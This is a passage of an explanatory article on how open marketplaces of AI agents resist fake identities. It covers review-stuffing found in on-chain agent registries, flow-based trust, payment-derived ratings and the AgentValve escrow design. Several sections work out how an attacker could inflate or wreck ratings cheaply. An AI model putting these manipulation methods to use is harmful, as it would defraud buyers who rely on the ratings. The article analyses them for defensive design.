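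By then the three chains had about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

The registry stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can review it from another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be the same party by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it and flagging those that shared a source. They removed the flagged reviewers' feedback and recalculated every agent's score.

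| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, and the 45 that Xiong and colleagues flagged had written 96% of its feedback.

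A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner, because one exchange or platform may fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also behaved like software, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same few scores and tags. Among agents that still had other feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

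The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single record of about −155,000 would lower that average to about 0. A median would prevent this, but an attacker could still control the median by adding more false records than there are existing ones. At Base's prices, 1,553 false records would cost about $4, plus the money to fund more wallets if the market counted each reviewer only once.

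Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a real payment or task. Fewer than 2% of records on each chain did so. Requiring it would make false reviews only slightly more expensive, because an owner can pay its own agent.

### Trust that passes through a partner

Suppose each link has a capacity equal to the amount of trust one agent places in another. This could be the value of the work the first agent has bought from the second without complaint. The maximum flow from a buyer to a stranger is the most trust that can pass between them, over all paths combined, without exceeding any link's capacity.

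Suppose an agent that writes market reports trusts its data collector and its translator with 10 units each. An attacker runs 10,000 fake identities. The collector has a link to one of them with a capacity of 3, the translator has a link to another with a capacity of 2, and no other honest agent has dealt with any of them. The attacker can give the links among its own identities a capacity of a million each, but every path from the report writer to the fake identities has to cross one of the two outside links, so at most 5 units of trust can reach them.

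A set of links that separates two agents in this way is called a cut. A standard theorem shows that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If the report writer trusted the collector with only 1 unit, the smallest cut would be that link plus the translator's link to the group, and the limit would fall to 3.

Triangles among the fake identities do not add to this figure. Triangles that include the buyer can still add to it, because a stranger that deals with several of the buyer's partners can receive trust through each of them. Flow-based trust therefore still makes use of shared partners, which are what made clustering useful for warnings.

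### Why one score for everyone fails

A market could instead calculate one score per agent from the whole network and show it to every buyer. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains in a later paper that a function is symmetric if relabeling the agents doesn't change their reputations, which means that reputations depend only on the pattern of links.

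An attacker can exploit a symmetric function by copying the entire market, with one fake identity for every agent and one fake deal for every real deal. The best-rated agent then has a double in the same position in the copy. Swapping the names of the two halves would not change the pattern of deals, so a symmetric function has to give the double the same top score, even though the double has done no honest work.

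The argument applies to average ratings, numbers of customers and any other measure that treats all identities alike. C is also symmetric in this sense, so a better way of calculating it can't make it safe to trust agents because their C is high.

Flow from a particular buyer is not symmetric, because it treats that buyer as special. The copied market contains a copy of the report writer, but no path leads from the real report writer to any of the fake identities, so they all score 0. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which ratings based on paths and flows resist Sybils. The drawback is that an agent no longer has one reputation. Two buyers with different partners can rate the same seller differently, as under private assessment, and a seller that one buyer trusts may be unable to show another that it is trustworthy.

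### Many identities with small scores

Maximum flow limits what each fake identity can score, but it doesn't limit their total if the buyer rates them one at a time. In the example, each identity can score 5, so their scores add up to 50,000, although the attacker earned only 5 units of trust from honest agents.

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem for networks such as file-sharing systems, where agents do work for others and receive work according to their reputation. They divide the total reputation of all the attacker's identities by the reputation that its honest work would earn under a single identity. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if this ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds identities, and maximum flow allows such attacks.

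In the attack that defeats it, one identity does some real work for an honest agent, and each of the others then claims to have worked for that identity. Stannat and colleagues prove that such an attack always succeeds if a reputation system has three properties:

- It is symmetric from the point of view of the agent doing the rating.
- Agents with no links don't affect anyone else's score.
- Any agent that a path of work connects to the rater gets some credit, and this credit doesn't shrink when other agents claim work for the same partner.

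Preventing the attack requires giving up the last property. Stannat and colleagues require that the combined score of agents attached to the same partner be no higher than one of them would have scored alone. They also require scores along a chain of identities to add up to a finite total. For example, if the first identity scores 5 and each later one scores half as much as the one before, an endless chain scores 10 in total.

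This protection also penalizes honest agents. If the table cleaner hires three real assistants who all do good work, the rule treats them the same as three fake ones, so they have to share a score that each of them deserves in full. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the system's ability to reward cooperation.

Their guarantee is also loose. An attacker who wants unlimited work must contribute unlimited work, but it could still take a hundred times what it gives. Limiting scores also doesn't always limit what an attacker receives. In some ratings based on random walks through the network, all agents' scores add up to 1, yet an attacker can still obtain far more work than it has done by creating two identities with very strong links to each other.

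More generally, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a reputation system can't be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. If they are right, an open market has to give up at least one of these properties. The two systems proposed in late 2026 differ in what they give up.

### Ratings made from payments

Ramji and colleagues, of the payments company Circle, tested flow-based ratings on real data. They collected records of 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, which lets software pay for an online service as part of its request. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 sellers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

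Their network links buyers only to sellers, so it has no triangles. A path to a new seller runs from the buyer to a seller it already uses, then to another customer of that seller, and then to the new seller. If the buyer tries the new seller, the links form a square, the pattern that Lind and colleagues counted instead of triangles.

Ramji and colleagues compare three ratings, which differ in how they use the buyer's own payments. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a seller it knows. One fellow customer has paid $8 each to that seller and the new seller, and another has paid $1 to each.

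- Maximum flow gives the new seller a rating of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
- The summation rating calculates the flow through each fellow customer separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of fellow customers, here two, and lets them share the result. The first customer can then carry the full 8, so the rating is 8.

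All three defend against Sybils in the same way. To create a path, a fake customer has to pay real money to a seller the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating can't exceed the total it has spent this way, however many identities it has.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on the 813 buyers who tried an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after a cutoff date. For each buyer, they used each rating to identify, from a list averaging 381 candidates, the seller that the buyer went on to choose. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own seller at the top of all 813 lists.

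| Rating | Chosen seller ranked first | Cost of first place on every list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Spending by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Strict maximum flow loses most of the information in the network because many sellers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending and end up tied. These ties affected 78% of buyers. The amplified rating picks the right seller almost as often as counting fellow customers does, and manipulating it costs 23 times as much. Counting all customers appears very secure only because one seller had such a large lead, and a place in the top 25 would have cost $310.

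The amplified rating still provides only modest security. The total of $8,259 is about $10 per buyer, and a place in the top 25 on every list costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. An attacker would need $291 to reach first place with the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612. The attack may also cost less than these figures, because Ramji and colleagues count the attacker's payments as lost, although the attacker receives real services that it may be able to use or resell.

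Payments also don't show whether the buyer was satisfied. If a seller takes the fee and returns the table untouched, the payment still counts in its favour. The test can't detect this because it measures whether a rating predicts buyers' choices, not whether they chose well. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller may be a better guide, since a cheated buyer is less likely to come back. In the amplified rating, counting days also gave the best predictions, ranking the chosen seller first in 25.5% of cases.

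### Reserving trust for each payment

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. It also prevents fake identities from each using the same trust, because when a buyer pays a seller, the system reserves capacity equal to the payment on every link along the route, and nobody else can use it until the job is settled. In the example with 10,000 fake identities, a payment of 3 to one of them leaves 2 units for the other 9,999 combined.

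What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth as much as the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- Bad feedback permanently removes the capacity from every link on the route.

At any moment, honest agents can therefore lose no more than the total capacity of their links to the attacker's group. Zhang and colleagues checked this with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities when ratings added up everyone's feedback, but stayed the same under AgentValve.

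False accusations remain possible, because an attacker can pose as a buyer and give bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. To do this, it must first pay an honest agent to gain a link into the honest part of the network. Routes also have a maximum length, and if that is six links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of trust between them. This still allows a lot of damage for the money, and the attacker also gets whatever its payments bought.

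The system can also block payments between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments between agents connected by a path. In 44 cases, all the available paths combined had too little capacity. Limits on the length and number of paths blocked some of the rest, and only 50 payments succeeded even when those limits were generous. In artificial networks with six outgoing links per agent and larger capacities, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits. Such a system may therefore be impractical in an open market's early months, while its trust network is still sparse.

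Cost is another obstacle for small jobs. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. Their ratings don't require agents to change how they pay, but the ratings are only advice and don't limit how much a buyer can lose.

### Honest groups that look fake

A trust network works best when honest agents have many links to each other across the whole market. Close-knit groups can have many links internally but too few to other groups. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found that four methods for spotting Sybils in social networks all ranked people by how well connected they were to a trusted starting person. The methods in effect picked out that person's own community, and honest people in other communities ranked near the bottom with the Sybils.

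Viswanath and colleagues tested this on artificial networks of 512 honest members. They rewired the links step by step, keeping each member's number of links the same, until the members formed two communities of 256 with only five links between them. At each step they attached 256 Sybils (fake identities) to random honest members through 40 links. All four methods became less accurate as the communities separated, and by the end they did little better than chance.

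This happens because about 20 of the Sybils' 40 links in the final network would lead into the starting person's community, compared with five from the other honest community. By this measure, the Sybils look more trustworthy than half of the honest members. A method that ranks the starting person's community first, the Sybils second and the other community last does no better than chance, because a random honest member outranks a random Sybil exactly half the time.

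Across eight real networks, including networks of Facebook users, physicists and Wikipedia voters, accuracy also fell as the division into communities became sharper, with a correlation of −0.81. An attacker who knows the network can do more damage by placing its links close to the starting person.

The problem comes from the lack of links between groups, not from the triangles within them. Suppose each link in the ten-agent networks described earlier can carry one unit of trust in either direction. Four units can then flow between any two agents in both the circle, where C is 1/2, and the network without triangles, where C is 0. But in the network of two nearly complete groups of five, where C is 0.7, only two links join the groups, so at most two units can flow from an agent in one group to an agent in the other.

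This seriously conflicts with the case for clustering. In Ali and Miller's theorem, the best network for enforcing cooperation consists of separate cliques. No trust can flow between separate cliques, so a buyer in one can't distinguish another honest clique from a group of fake identities created for a few dollars. Adding links between groups would help honest strangers, but each new link to an agent that turns out to be fake also raises the amount an attacker can take. To get the benefits of both clustering and links between groups, a market needs groups that overlap, so that many agents have partners in more than one.

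Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) distinguish methods that try to detect Sybils from those that tolerate them but limit what they can gain. Anduin and AgentValve tolerate Sybils and never declare anyone fake. This harms honest groups less, since a buyer can still make small purchases across a weak connection. But an honest seller in a distant group faces the same low limit as an attacker there and has to turn down larger jobs.

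Newcomers are in the same position, because nobody has dealt with them yet. In Anduin, a buyer has no rating for a new seller until another buyer who shares a seller with the first one tries it, and a new buyer can't rate anyone. The test of Anduin's ratings included only sellers with at least two customers, so it doesn't show how newcomers would fare.

AgentValve lets a new seller buy its first capacity, which is the maximum value of unsettled work it can have. The seller pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link of the same value from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system's designers chose to trust from the start. A seller that pays $5 can have at most $5 of unsettled work at first. If it always works at its limit and gets good feedback, its capacity doubles with each job, so after three jobs it can accept one worth $40. Capacity can't grow faster than this, and growing this fast requires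 buyers with enough trusted routes to the seller.

### New names and broken trust

Path-based trust penalises a cheat for resetting its identity, even if no one recognises it when it returns. Links belong to an identity, so a cheat that takes a new name loses all of them. Under AgentValve, it has to pay $5 to receive $5 of trust, so it only breaks even if it steals the first $5 payment. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, but they can earn it back through later work.

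This protection depends on buyers noticing that they have been cheated. If a buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, AgentValve releases the reserved capacity and the seller can steal the same amount again. If a seller with $5 of capacity does this ten times undetected, honest agents lose $50. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A longer deadline would catch more fraud but would keep honest agents' capacity reserved for longer.

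A trusted agent that starts cheating is a harder problem, because its links are genuine. The seller with $40 of capacity built it up by doing $35 of good work. It can now accept $40 of jobs at once and do none of them, and starting again costs only $5. The trust network doesn't make this theft less likely, but it does show how much could be lost, and a market could use that figure to set the seller's stake.

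Bad feedback can also reduce trust in innocent agents. If the report writer paid the cheat through its link to the data collector, the writer's bad feedback about the cheat also lowers its trust in the collector, even though the collector had merely had a good experience with the cheat.

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers a buyer already uses. If the attacker does own one, its fake customers can pay that seller and lose only the fees, since the attacker keeps the money. Suppose the buyer has paid this seller $4, and the attacker creates 100 fake customers that each pay $4 to that seller and $4 to a new seller the attacker also owns. By Ramji and colleagues' formulas, the new seller's summation and amplified ratings both rise to 400, for about $3.40 in fees. Its maximum-flow rating stays at 4, because the fake customers must share the buyer's own $4. An attacker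 who owns just one of the buyer's existing sellers can therefore inflate without limit the two ratings that predict buyers' choices well.

An agent's owner can also sell its ERC-8004 identity, which is a token, and the feedback stays with that token. The buyer inherits every link that the agent earned, and an owner who replaces the agent's model keeps those links too.

Letting old links expire limits how long this inherited trust lasts. In their main test, Ramji and colleagues counted payments from the previous 90 days, and the amplified rating ranked the chosen seller first for 22.8% of buyers. With 30 days, that rose slightly to 24.7%, although the share of buyers with a path to the seller they went on to choose fell from 91% to 83%. With 15 days, the chosen seller came first for only 12.9%. In this market, at least, a buyer could ignore payments older than 30 days without making its ratings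 less accurate.
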